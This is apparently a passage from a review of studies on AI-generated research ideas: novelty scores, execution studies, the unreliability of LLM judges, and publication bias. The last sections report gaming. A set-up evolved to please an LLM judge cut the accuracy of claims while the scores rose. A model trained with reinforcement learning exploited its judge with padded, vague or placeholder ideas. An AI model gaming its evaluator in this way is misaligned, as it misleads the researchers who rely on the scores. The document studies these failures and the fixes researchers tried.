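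These results are compatible with the arithmetic of false positives, because Shi and Evans's measure detects unusual questions, whereas the prior-odds calculation concerns improbable answers. Their measure would score "plastic leaching destroys the enzyme" and "plastic leaching does not affect the enzyme" alike, because both use the same keywords. Citations also measure attention, so it is not very remarkable that surprising papers collect them.

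This correlation has a further limit as the basis for a reward. Shi and Evans could study only papers that had passed peer review, and they expect the link between surprise and impact to depend on reviewers' scepticism of novel work. The thousands of odd combinations an assistant might submit would not have been through that review.

*Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* defends publishing first and then replicating only the findings that attract interest. In the middle row of the table, replicating every positive result would take 125 studies, while replicating the most interesting tenth would take about 13. Using interest to choose what to check is close to Peirce's economy of research. But this approach depends on researchers doing the replications, and *Are Psychology Journals Anti-replication?* cites a study of 100 high-impact journals in which replications made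 up 1 per cent of published studies.

### Paying for the question instead of the answer

Some journals have tried to remove the reward for surprising results by publishing registered reports. Reviewers assess the question and the method, and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers and recorded whether the data supported the first hypothesis in each. *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* (Tsai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) did the same for sport science. A third paper, *Registered reports*, examined an early version of the format in parapsychology, the study of claims such as telepathy.

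| Field and measure | Positive in registered reports | Positive in ordinary papers |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, first hypothesis | 44% | 96% |
| Sport science, first hypothesis | 70% | 86% |
| Sport science, all hypotheses | 54% | 79% |
| Parapsychology, all statistical tests | 8.4% | 28.4% |

With a power of 0.8, researchers would get positive results only 80 per cent of the time even if every idea they tested were true. A rate of 96 per cent therefore requires either extremely powerful studies of ideas that are almost certain to be true or a good deal of selection. Tests with a power of 0.8 would produce a rate of 44 per cent if about 52 per cent of the ideas were true.

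However, authors might choose registered reports for ideas they expect to fail. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023) matched each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers and still found fewer supported hypotheses in the registered reports. Matching cannot remove every difference in authors' reasons for choosing the format. The sport science comparison is also weak, because it includes only ten registered reports and the difference for first hypotheses was not significant.

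Parapsychology is a useful extreme case. If telepathy and similar powers do not exist, about 5 per cent of honest tests should still come out positive. The positive rate in registered reports, 8.4 per cent, is statistically compatible with that figure, but the rate in ordinary papers, 28.4 per cent, is far above it. Differences in topic did not explain the gap.

Removing the reward for striking results does not seem to have made research dull. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as much more rigorous and found no difference in novelty or creativity. But O'Mahony found that papers in both formats still received more citations when they had more positive findings.

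### What a model learns from the published record

Language models learn about science largely from this literature, which contains few failures. According to *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research*, 98 per cent of positive antidepressant trials are published, compared with 48 per cent of negative ones. If half of 100 trials were positive, readers would see 49 successes and 24 failures, and might conclude that two thirds had succeeded. In the 2026 replication project, about 90 per cent of a sample of published claims were significant, but only about half of the papers tested replicated. A model that based its expectations on the published claims would be badly calibrated.

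Unpublished failures also distort judgements of novelty. Suppose twenty laboratories have tested the mould explanation and dropped it without publishing anything. An assistant that searches the literature will find nothing about it and mark it as novel. If one of the twenty got a positive result by chance and published it, the assistant will find only that paper, which supports the explanation. A reward for novelty could therefore send assistants back to ideas that people have already tried and abandoned.

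There is still little direct evidence that AI systems inherit this bias, although language models tend not to propose null hypotheses, which fits the prediction. Gu and Krenn, who built SciMuse, acknowledge in *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* that systems that rely on established concepts favour topics already common in the literature and may miss emerging ones. This bias towards topics that have received attention is related to a bias towards positive results, but not quite the same.

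Training data also includes replication studies and criticism of publication bias, so models could in principle learn to discount published results. Training on checked outcomes would help more. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) conclude that training a model on its own output works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they can't. Most laboratory results take a long time to check. If assistants write up only their successes and later models train on those papers, the shortage of negative results will get worse, even though an assistant could log every failed test with almost no effort.

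## Do AI ideas that sound novel hold up when they are tested?

The easiest way to test an AI system's research ideas is to ask experts to rate them, but carrying the ideas out and looking at the results is a better test. Researchers have done both with the same set of ideas, and the experts' ratings predicted the results poorly.

### What experts thought of the proposals

The first large studies used models from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle text, to write one proposal each. Each proposal had to describe a new way of prompting language models, or wording their instructions.

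Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. For each topic, it generated 4,000 short ideas, then ranked the roughly 200 that were not near-duplicates in a tournament. A language model rewrote all the proposals in one style so that the writing would not reveal their source. Seventy-nine researchers then reviewed the proposals and scored them from 1 to 10.

| Score before testing | Human ideas | AI ideas |
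|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 |

Only the AI ideas' lead in novelty was statistically significant in all three of Si and colleagues' analyses. The human ideas may not have been their writers' best. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their ideas in the top 43 per cent of all their past ideas.

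The reviewers were not very consistent either. When Si and colleagues split them into two halves, the halves agreed on which ideas belonged near the top or the bottom only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The reviewers were in effect scoring interestingness, since their overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10).

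Gu and Krenn asked about interest directly in their SciMuse study, *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*. GPT-4 wrote project ideas tailored to group leaders at the Max Planck Society, a German research organisation, and the group leaders rated how interesting the ideas were. The average rating was 2.40 out of 5 and the most common was 1, although about a quarter of the ideas scored 4 or 5. Gu and Krenn treat interest as a sign that an idea deserves more thought, which is a weaker endorsement than deciding to work on it.

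Some of the ideas combined pairs of concepts that a model predicted would attract many citations. The group leaders rated these slightly less interesting than ideas built from random pairs (2.35 versus 2.45), although the evidence for a real difference is weak. They also gave lower ratings when the proposed collaborator worked in a more distant field, perhaps because they disliked interdisciplinary projects or preferred their own subject.

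In a small blind comparison, six group leaders gave average ratings of 2.47 to ideas that doctoral students had written in ten minutes each, 2.50 to GPT-4's ideas and 2.58 to the newer GPT-5.2's. These differences are too small to be meaningful. Nobody carried out the ideas, so the ratings cannot show which would have worked.

### What happened when researchers carried the ideas out

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited other researchers to carry out the proposals from the first study. Each researcher chose some preferred topics and received a random proposal on one of them, without learning whether a person or a model had written it. They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method.

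Forty-three researchers finished, 19 working from human ideas and 24 from AI ideas. They spent an average of 103 hours each. Fifty-eight experts then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing which ideas came from AI. The table compares the new scores with those the same ideas received as proposals. The changes are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Score | Human, before | Human, after | Change | AI, before | AI, after | Change |
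|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also finished below the human ideas on all four, but these final differences were not statistically significant when each idea counted once. When each of the 181 reviews counts separately, the human ideas score significantly higher on everything except novelty, but this analysis is less trustworthy because reviews of the same project are not independent. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but it doesn't establish that they ended up worse.

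Chance may explain part of the fall in scores. Reviewers' scores are noisy, so a group of ideas that starts with unusually high scores will tend to drop back when new reviewers score it. The 24 AI ideas started at 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while AI ideas in the whole first study averaged about 5.5. Chance could therefore explain up to half a point of the 1.88-point fall in effectiveness. It could explain little of the fall in novelty, because the 24 ideas started close to the average for novelty.

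The early scores were also a poor way to choose among the ideas. In most cases they correlated only weakly with the later scores, and for excitement about AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative. A laboratory that funded only the AI proposals rated most exciting would probably have done no better than by choosing at random.

### Why the scores fell

Reviewers of the original proposals often assumed the method would work. One wrote of an AI idea for reducing social bias, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the experiments had succeeded. They could see, for example, that one AI-proposed method for making a model more empathetic did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.

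After the experiments, reviewers also pointed out weaknesses that had been in the proposals all along but that hardly anyone had raised at that stage. They complained that one project did not use the same measures as earlier work, that another compared its method only with the simplest alternatives, and that a third needed too much computing.

Some AI plans were impractical. One proposed asking native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers, and a reviewer had found this part exciting. The researcher assigned the idea used an LLM judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. Researchers dropped human evaluations in this way from six AI ideas but from no human ideas. Si and colleagues found much the same results when they left those six out.

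The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, since testing an idea does not change how much it differs from earlier work. The overlap with earlier work may have been easier to see in the finished papers, or the first reviewers may have been responding partly to how original the proposals sounded.

The study covers only prompting methods and one 2024 model, and its final scores are still opinions, although better informed ones. The proposals were also conjectures, with plans for experiments but no results, like the mould answer, so the study cannot show how often reviewers would catch invented runs like those in the daylight answer.

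### Matching ideas to later papers

Another way to test ideas is to compare them with what researchers later publish. In *HINDSIGHT*, Jiang (2026) had Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, propose 200 ideas about AI. For half of them, the model could look up papers published before June 2023. For the other half, it had only the name of the topic. Jiang then compared the ideas with 27,589 papers from the following thirty months.

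A program first finds the later papers whose meaning is close enough to the idea. Each of these papers gets a score of

0.6 × c + 0.4 × v

where c is its citation count, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and v is 1 if it appeared at a leading conference and 0 if it did not. The idea receives the score of its best match, or zero if it has none.

An LLM judge rated the same ideas for novelty, feasibility and expected impact. Among the 100 ideas based on earlier papers, those rated more novel tended to have lower match scores (correlation −0.29). The correlation with the match score was +0.25 for feasibility and −0.22 for expected impact. These correlations are modest, since even −0.29 accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in ranking. None of the three correlations was significant among the other 100 ideas.

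Jiang's examples suggest that the judge may favor broad ideas over specific ones. It gave 8 out of 10 to a plan for a game-theoretic framework for AI alignment, which was too broad to match any paper. It gave 7.33 to a specific proposal for making image generators more efficient, which matched a later paper.

However, the measure has several problems.

- **It works against novelty.** A novel idea is less likely to resemble the papers that other people publish soon afterwards. Some negative correlation is almost built in.
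- **It rewards popularity instead of truth.** A correct idea that nobody takes up within thirty months scores zero, while a false one does well if a celebrated paper made the same mistake. The median score of the ideas based on earlier papers was 0.403, which is about what a leading conference paper with hardly any citations would receive.
- **It favours crowded topics.** An idea on a popular subject has more papers to match, and only its best match counts.
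- **The model may have seen some of the answers.** Llama's training data ran to December 2023, six months into the period it was supposed to be anticipating.

Jiang acknowledges that the score favours conformity and that a score of zero does not prove an idea is bad. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked whether unmatched ideas are overlooked opportunities. They had six models write more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science, using literature up to the end of 2025, and compared the proposals with human papers published between January and August 2026. By their measure, the proposals shared ideas with the papers only about 18 per cent as much as the papers did with one another.

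Experts then reviewed a selection of the proposals and papers without knowing which were by AI. They rated the AI proposals below the human papers, especially for expected success, and the proposals that matched no paper received the lowest ratings. This gives some support to Jiang's approach, because it suggests that failing to match a paper is usually a sign of a weaker idea. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain the matches, because models trained before 2026 matched more human ideas than later models did.

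But the experts were again judging untested ideas. The comparison also favours the human papers, whose authors already had their results when they wrote the papers. And several of the models were small and fast, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

### Asking authors about their own puzzles

People who have just studied a question may be the best-informed judges of hypotheses about it. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took scientific puzzles from preprints (papers posted before peer review). They gave 26 language models each puzzle and its background, but not the preprint authors' own hypotheses, and then asked those authors to rate the models' hypotheses.

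Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable answers. Each received five hypotheses about their own paper and rated them on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue them. This produced 25,139 sets of ratings.

The more a hypothesis resembled the author's own, the more probable and feasible the author rated it, and the less novel (the coefficients were 3.42, 2.29 and −3.15). Authors were also more willing to pursue these familiar ideas. Rated probability predicted their willingness about two and a half times as strongly as novelty did (0.31 against 0.12). These scientists differed from the reviewers in the 2024 study, whose overall scores mainly followed excitement and novelty, possibly because people value novelty more when somebody else would do the work.

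Probability ratings are opinions, and authors may rate ideas like their own as probable either because their data supported those ideas or because they are fond of them. The survey can't distinguish between these reasons. Senior scientists were less willing than their junior colleagues to pursue the ideas, even when both groups rated them equally highly. All respondents knew that the hypotheses came from AI, and none rated human hypotheses for comparison.

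### The missing null hypotheses

Bao and colleagues also looked for null hypotheses, which predict that something has no effect (for example, that the colour of a storage tube makes no difference to the enzyme). Human authors proposed one in only 0.8 per cent of papers, and every model proposed them much less often. In 90.6 per cent of the cases where the authors proposed a null hypothesis, none of the models did.

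Giving the models more of the paper to read did not close the gap, and research agents that could search the web also rarely proposed null hypotheses. Bao and colleagues suggest that the models learned this tendency from a literature in which null results are scarce. Training models to please people seems a less likely cause, because models without that training did not consistently propose more null hypotheses. The researchers who wrote the papers had the advantage of experience and preliminary results that the models never saw.

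People seldom propose null hypotheses, so only a few ideas are missing, but those few can be valuable. A null hypothesis that contradicts what everyone expects fits Davis's account of what makes a claim interesting, and it may save other laboratories from pursuing an effect that does not exist.

The published literature may be changing in the same direction. Bao and colleagues examined the abstracts of 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share that mentioned a null finding or hypothesis had been rising, but it fell after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. AI polishing doesn't seem to explain the drop, because null statements remained when a model polished 100,000 older abstracts. The timing alone can't show that AI caused the drop, since research topics may have changed too.

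### How AI ideas differ as a group

A reviewer who reads one proposal cannot tell whether the same model would suggest something similar to everyone. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, therefore compared whole collections of ideas. For each of 11,683 published papers, they identified four to eight earlier papers it probably built on. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and asked for a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, also classified all the human and AI ideas by the gap they addressed and the method they used.

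| Type of idea | Human papers | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Gap: separate lines of work need connecting | 12.1% | 47.1% to 64.2% |
| Method: combine or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5% to 38.7% |

Chen and colleagues also summarised the main step in each idea from two of the models. That step was to integrate things in 34 per cent of the models' ideas, compared with about 2 per cent of the human ideas. Replacing one part of an existing method with something else was the main step in 9 per cent of the human ideas and 1 per cent of the models' ideas.

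The task itself may encourage models to combine papers, since it gives them several and asks them to find a gap across them. The pattern persisted when Chen and colleagues reworded the prompt and when they let two models read the full papers. The human ideas had also passed peer review, which may have removed some weak combinations.

This habit may help explain the novelty scores in the 2024 study. An unusual combination looks original when read on its own, and each reviewer read only a few proposals. Someone who had read hundreds of the model's other ideas would find the same combination less original.

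The two studies' findings seem to conflict on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Bao and colleagues found that hypotheses from ordinary chat models were very similar to one another, while those from reasoning models were as varied as the human ones. Chen and colleagues switched reasoning on in two models and found that their ideas became more alike. The share of ideas meant to connect separate lines of work rose from 50 to 71 per cent in one model and from 52 to 59 per cent in the other.

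Both findings can be true because Bao and colleagues measured how far apart the hypotheses were in meaning, while Chen and colleagues looked at the kind of step that produced each idea. A model could propose combining enzymes with plastics, then with light sensors, then with weather records. These ideas differ a good deal in meaning, but the model produced each one by combining two subjects.

### Experiments with newer models

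The model in the 2025 execution study is now more than two years old. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested six recent models in October 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model read seven new papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, once working alone and once as a team of several copies. Before any experiment ran, the model set a threshold that the result should pass, estimated the chance of passing it, and ranked its five experiments.

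A separate AI agent then attempted every experiment, including those ranked last, with 45 minutes on one graphics processor. Of 415 experiments, 412 produced a result. Three models reviewed the work, and the literature was searched for similar experiments. In all, 194 experiments (47 per cent) were sound, valuable and new.

The reviewers considered 126 of the experiments both non-obvious and more than a check on the original paper. Of these, 73 (58 per cent) were sound, valuable and new, compared with 121 (42 per cent) of the other 289. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two thirds of the non-obvious experiments, so differences between the models may partly explain the gap. Even so, the more original experiments were not less sound here.

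The non-obvious experiments passed their thresholds less often, which resembles the drop in the 2025 study, but a missed threshold does not mean that the idea was false. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually set stricter tests, requiring the whole margin of error to clear the threshold instead of just the best estimate. In one case, four agents tested the same hypothesis, and the reviewers thought all four results supported it. Three agents had predicted a difference of at least 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had predicted at least 8 and failed. About half of the sound experiments that missed their thresholds still gave informative evidence.

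The models were less good at choosing among their own ideas. The experiment a model ranked first was more likely than a random pick to be the one the reviewers valued most. But Kanke found no evidence that picking by this ranking was better than picking the experiment the model had written first.

These results are encouraging about current models, but they do not show that the 2025 gap has closed. Kanke had no human ideas for comparison, and a 45-minute experiment is a much easier test than 100 hours of work. The three reviewers were language models, and two of them were among the six models that proposed the experiments.

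Other studies from 2026 are less favourable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two cases in which researchers reviewed AI agents' work on subjects they had written papers about themselves. They scored the work 2 and 1 out of 6, and criticised its poorly motivated experiments and lack of a novel contribution. One agent had tried a few signals from inside a model without success and concluded that no such signal could work. Two cases are too few to generalise from, but they show that an agent can finish a project without finding a worthwhile question.

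*The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026), a study of economics papers, also found that AI papers trailed human ones by more on the quality of the idea (2.23 standard deviations) than on its execution (0.90). When people work with AI, their proposals may score about the same as purely human ones even before testing. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), reviewers scored proposals from people working with AI only 0.04 points higher than those from people working together, and the purely human proposals did better on feasibility.

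For some research problems, ideas can be judged by a numerical result instead of by opinion. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to test ideas from Claude 4.5 models and GPT-5, and showed the models the results before asking for more ideas.

| Task | Starting point | Best AI result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a small model on mathematics problems | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
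| Time to train a small language model | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The best result in mathematics came from removing two parts of a standard training method and tuning the settings carefully. A reviewer would probably not have rated that idea highly for novelty.

An AI model can also be asked for unexpected claims without losing accuracy. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) used claims about neural network design that they could check exactly against a complete table of results. When Claude Sonnet simply wrote ten claims, 79 per cent were true. When it drafted thirty and kept ten, after being told to prefer claims that it believed but expected other models to doubt, 83 per cent were true. The study tested this on one model and one dataset, and laboratories rarely have a complete table of answers.

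## What happens when a system is optimised for judged novelty?

Developers can train a model on an LLM judge's scores, or use an optimiser to rewrite the model's instructions until the scores rise. Both methods rely on the judge to recognise novelty, and recent tests suggest that judges do this unreliably.

### Can LLM judges recognise novelty?

In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) built a test from papers submitted to the 2022 and 2023 ICLR machine learning conferences. They kept only papers whose reviewers roughly agreed on a novelty score. They used a language model to condense each paper into a short research idea, and converted the reviewers' scores to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). Seven models then scored 277 of these ideas, using the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers per idea on average.

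The models mostly answered 3 or 4, and none of them correctly identified a single idea that the reviewers had placed at 1. The main measure was F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of a category's ideas that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-5, the best model, averaged 17.2 out of 100 across the five categories. Based on the number of ideas in each category, random guessing would score about 18. GPT-5's answers were off by 0.93 points on average, while a judge that always answered 3 would be off by 0.86.

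The models' written explanations were much better than their scores. A language model compared GPT-5's explanations with the reviewers' arguments and judged that GPT-5 had covered about 90 per cent of the arguments about what was already known and 86 per cent of those about what was new. A developer who read only the explanations could easily trust the scores too much.

Newer models have the same habit. *Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) tested six, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, and the best scored 17.1. The researchers then tried a different method on open models, training a simple classifier to predict the reviewers' score from the numbers inside the model at the end of its reasoning. This beat the best alternative by 22.3 per cent on average, which the paper takes as evidence that models contain more information about novelty than their answers show. That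 may be so, but the best result was still only 25.2.

LLM judges can also disagree with experts about which idea is more original. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) gave models the background papers for a published study and asked for five research questions. In 50 cases, two experts and two LLM judges compared the best of GPT-5.5's five questions with the question the study had pursued. The experts did not know which was which. The table shows which question each evaluator considered less obvious.

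| Evaluator | GPT-5.5's question | Authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts agreed with each other in 60 per cent of cases, but with the judges in only 22 to 40 per cent. They found many of the generated questions narrow, like small adjustments to one of the background papers. Gemini could detect this when asked directly. It rated questions from 0 to 3 for staying too close to a single source, and gave the authors' questions an average of 0.47. Even the broadest of each model's five questions averaged between 1.00 and 1.55. The judge's instructions for scoring novelty had not mentioned narrowness. However, the expert comparison is small and the authors' questions came from highly cited papers, so these results don't show that the models' questions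 were worse than typical human ones.

A single sentence in a judge's instructions can also change its verdict. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) paired ideas from highly rated ICLR papers, which reviewers had praised for their originality, with ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in one attempt without consulting the literature. A computer science professor compared 30 of the pairs and chose the human idea every time, although the strongest judge had got 25 of them wrong.

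In one prompt, Sternlicht and colleagues told the judge that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was novel. When they removed the mention of reviewers, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 52.6 percentage points, to below chance, and its verdict changed on 55.8 per cent of the pairs. It cannot have been right both times on those pairs, even if some of the labels were wrong.

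The usual remedies helped little. Reducing a judge's reasoning effort lowered its performance by at most 7 points, and some judges did better with less. Showing judges related papers improved some of them by up to 16 points but had no effect on others. In one case a judge correctly classified an idea as novel, then reclassified it as an obvious combination after it was given papers about each of the idea's two parts.

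Some judges did well. Claude Opus 4.6 had an average F1 of 88.9 when it assessed these ideas one at a time, though it only had to separate highly original ideas from weak ones, which is easier than placing ideas on a five-point scale. The best prompt for one judge could also make another perform worse, so a developer would need to test prompts on ideas of known novelty that are similar to the assistant's own.

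### When a literature search misses the point

Searching the literature should help a system recognise old ideas, but keyword searches can miss a familiar technique described in different words. Schopf and Färber cite an evaluation of The AI Scientist in which Beel and colleagues found that the system's novelty check relied on superficial keyword searches and often passed established techniques as new. One of these was micro-batching, which means processing training data in small portions.

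A later version of The AI Scientist checks novelty by searching repeatedly until it reaches a verdict. Sternlicht and colleagues compared this checker and another specialised one with ordinary prompts. Their cheapest prompt scored 8 to 29 points higher than either checker, at as little as one thirty-second of the cost.

An automated evaluator can find the paper an idea came from and still call the idea novel. In *IdeaReward*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed four automated evaluators 50 ideas from papers published in 2025. Three of the evaluators could look up earlier work. The evaluators called between 42 and 100 per cent of the ideas novel. Intern-Atlas, the worst of them, retrieved the original paper for 80 per cent of the ideas but rated every idea as novel.

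### Why selection magnifies a judge's errors

An assistant may write hundreds of ideas and keep only the one that the judge scores highest. That idea is likely to be better than average, but the judge is also likely to have overrated it.

Suppose each of 100 ideas gets a score equal to its true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. The highest of 100 values from a bell curve is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score is about 2.51 × 1.41, or 3.5, above the mean. On average, half of this lead comes from quality and half from error, about 1.8 standard deviations each, so the top-scored idea is good but only half as far above average as its score.

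| Ideas to choose from | Winner's lead in score | Part due to quality | Part due to error | Quality lead with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

Writing more ideas therefore improves the winner, but it increases the winner's error by the same amount. With a less reliable judge, error accounts for more of the lead:

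share due to error = error variance / (quality variance + error variance)

If the standard deviation of the errors is twice that of quality, the share is 4 / (1 + 4), or 80 per cent. Averaging several judges' scores reduces independent errors, but not errors the judges have in common. In the comparison by Sinhahajari and colleagues, for example, both judges leaned towards GPT-5.5's questions while both experts leaned the other way.

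In this example, choosing the top score is still much better than choosing at random, because the judge's errors are unrelated to quality. Selection does harm if the judge tends to give worse ideas higher scores. Jiang found a correlation of −0.29 between judged novelty and resemblance to later papers. If both followed a bell curve, the idea judged most novel out of 100 would be about 0.7 standard deviations below average in its resemblance to later papers. An optimiser can do more harm, because it can learn what the judge overrates and produce more of it.

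### Evolving a system to please a judge

Yang and Shi tested this with claims they could check exactly. The first set of results they used, NAS-Bench-201, records the accuracy of 15,625 small neural networks. Each network has six connections, each with one of five operations, which gives 5⁶ designs. Each claim is about how the effect of one change depends on another part of the network, for example that putting a certain operation on one connection helps less when another connection is missing.

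A program checks a claim by averaging the effect of the change over all networks that meet the condition and subtracting the average over all those that don't. The claim is true if the difference has the stated direction and is at least 2 percentage points on each of three image datasets. One claim narrowly counted as false because its differences were 1.93, 2.73 and 2.57 points. Of the 1,740 possible claims, 198 are true. The second set, HPOBench, covers 30,000 combinations of settings for another kind of network, and 41 of its 296 possible claims are true.

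Claude Opus 5.5 judged each set of claims, giving up to 10 points for novelty and up to 10 for quality. Opus was also the optimiser, which read the scored results and proposed changes to the set-up around the model that wrote the claims, including its instructions, the roles it played and the rule for choosing among its drafts. The process ran for three rounds, with three candidate set-ups in each.

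Yang and Shi evolved the set-up with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on NAS-Bench-201, then used it unchanged with two other models and on HPOBench. They ran it 24 times in each case and compared it with a simple request for ten claims. The judge's scores below are out of 20.

| Benchmark and model | Precision, simple request | Precision, evolved set-up | Fall in precision | Judge's score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
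| NAS-Bench-201, Sonnet | 79% | 43% | 46% | Not judged in this round |
| NAS-Bench-201, Opus | 87% | 28% | 68% | 8.25 to 8.88 |
| NAS-Bench-201, GPT-6 Astra | 69% | 26% | 62% | 8.04 to 8.63 |
| HPOBench, Sonnet | 82% | 43% | 48% | 8.12 to 9.17 |
| HPOBench, Opus | 90% | 42% | 53% | 8.17 to 9.96 |
| HPOBench, GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 35% | 61% | 8.33 to 8.63 |

The evolved instructions banned two types of claim "because experts find them obvious". The first type is about what a change replaces, and is often just the observation that replacing a weak component helps more than replacing a strong one. The second is about conditions in which the changed component has nothing to do, for example because it is disconnected.

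These were the types most often true. Of all possible claims about NAS-Bench-201, 27.5 per cent of the first type are true. So are 17.3 per cent of those that involve a removed connection, a slightly broader group than the second type. The remaining claims, of which only 6.7 per cent are true, rose from 3 to 74 per cent of Sonnet's output. If Sonnet had picked claims at random within each type, this shift alone would have lowered its precision from about 24 to about 10 per cent.

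The bans do not explain the whole loss. On HPOBench, 35 to 43 per cent of the evolved set-up's claims were true, compared with 80 to 96 per cent of claims of the same type that the models made when given a simple request. One likely reason is that the new rule favoured claims on which an informed expert could plausibly bet either way. Such claims are interesting because nobody is sure of them, so many will be false. Davis's recipe for interesting theories has the same weakness.

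Before any optimisation, the judge tended to give higher quality ratings to sets with more true claims (correlation 0.53). But it tended to give higher novelty ratings to claims that other models rated as unlikely, and an optimiser could raise the total score by increasing novelty.

Yang and Shi checked whether the judge was just responding to persuasive explanations. The evolved instructions told the model to name a mechanism for each claim and explain why the opposite was also plausible. With the explanations removed, the judge still preferred the evolved sets in four of six comparisons, always because it rated them higher for novelty. A second judge, GPT-6 Astra, rated them higher for novelty but lower for quality in all six, so its total rose by at most 0.33 points. Using a judge from another company would therefore have removed much of the apparent gain, but it would not have shown how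 many claims were false. The precision measurements showed that, whereas even the researchers' own score for truth beyond what other models expected rose in two of the six cases.

This was one set-up from one optimiser run, so it shows that optimising for a judge can sharply reduce precision, but not how often that happens. Precision also fell, from 40 to 3 per cent, in a small trial on a private table of results from another field. Claims about network components are much simpler than most research ideas, but a similar loss would be harder to notice without a table of answers.

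### Training a model on a judge's verdicts

The optimiser in that experiment changed only the set-up around a model, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model itself. During training, the model produces thousands of ideas, any of which may happen to exploit a weakness in the judge.

Salimi and colleagues tried more than fifty prompting strategies for their judge while training a model to propose research ideas. The model learned to write very long ideas, vague ideas that could fit almost anything, and detailed ideas that did not answer the question. In the most extreme case, it wrote placeholders that the judge filled in itself.

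One remedy was to have the judge match ideas to published abstracts instead of rating the ideas' novelty, because language models are better at detecting similarity. The researchers used papers released after the model's training data ended, so that the model could not recall the answers from training.

They also replaced the single judge with a panel of three copies of one model. Two analysts break the idea and the abstract into their main methods and debate whether these match, ignoring details such as the choice of dataset. An evaluator then reads the debate and decides. They also changed the training algorithm to give each answer equal weight whatever its length, because the standard version gives long answers too much influence and so encourages padding.

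The panel had perfect precision on the 177 expert-labelled examples, but its recall was 0.30, so it rewarded only three in ten of the ideas that experts considered a match. Perfect precision is also less reassuring with so few approvals. A panel that approved 20 ideas without a mistake, for instance, could still plausibly have a true error rate as high as 14 per cent. The examples also came from training runs during the judge's development, so they may not include tricks that a model would learn against the final panel.

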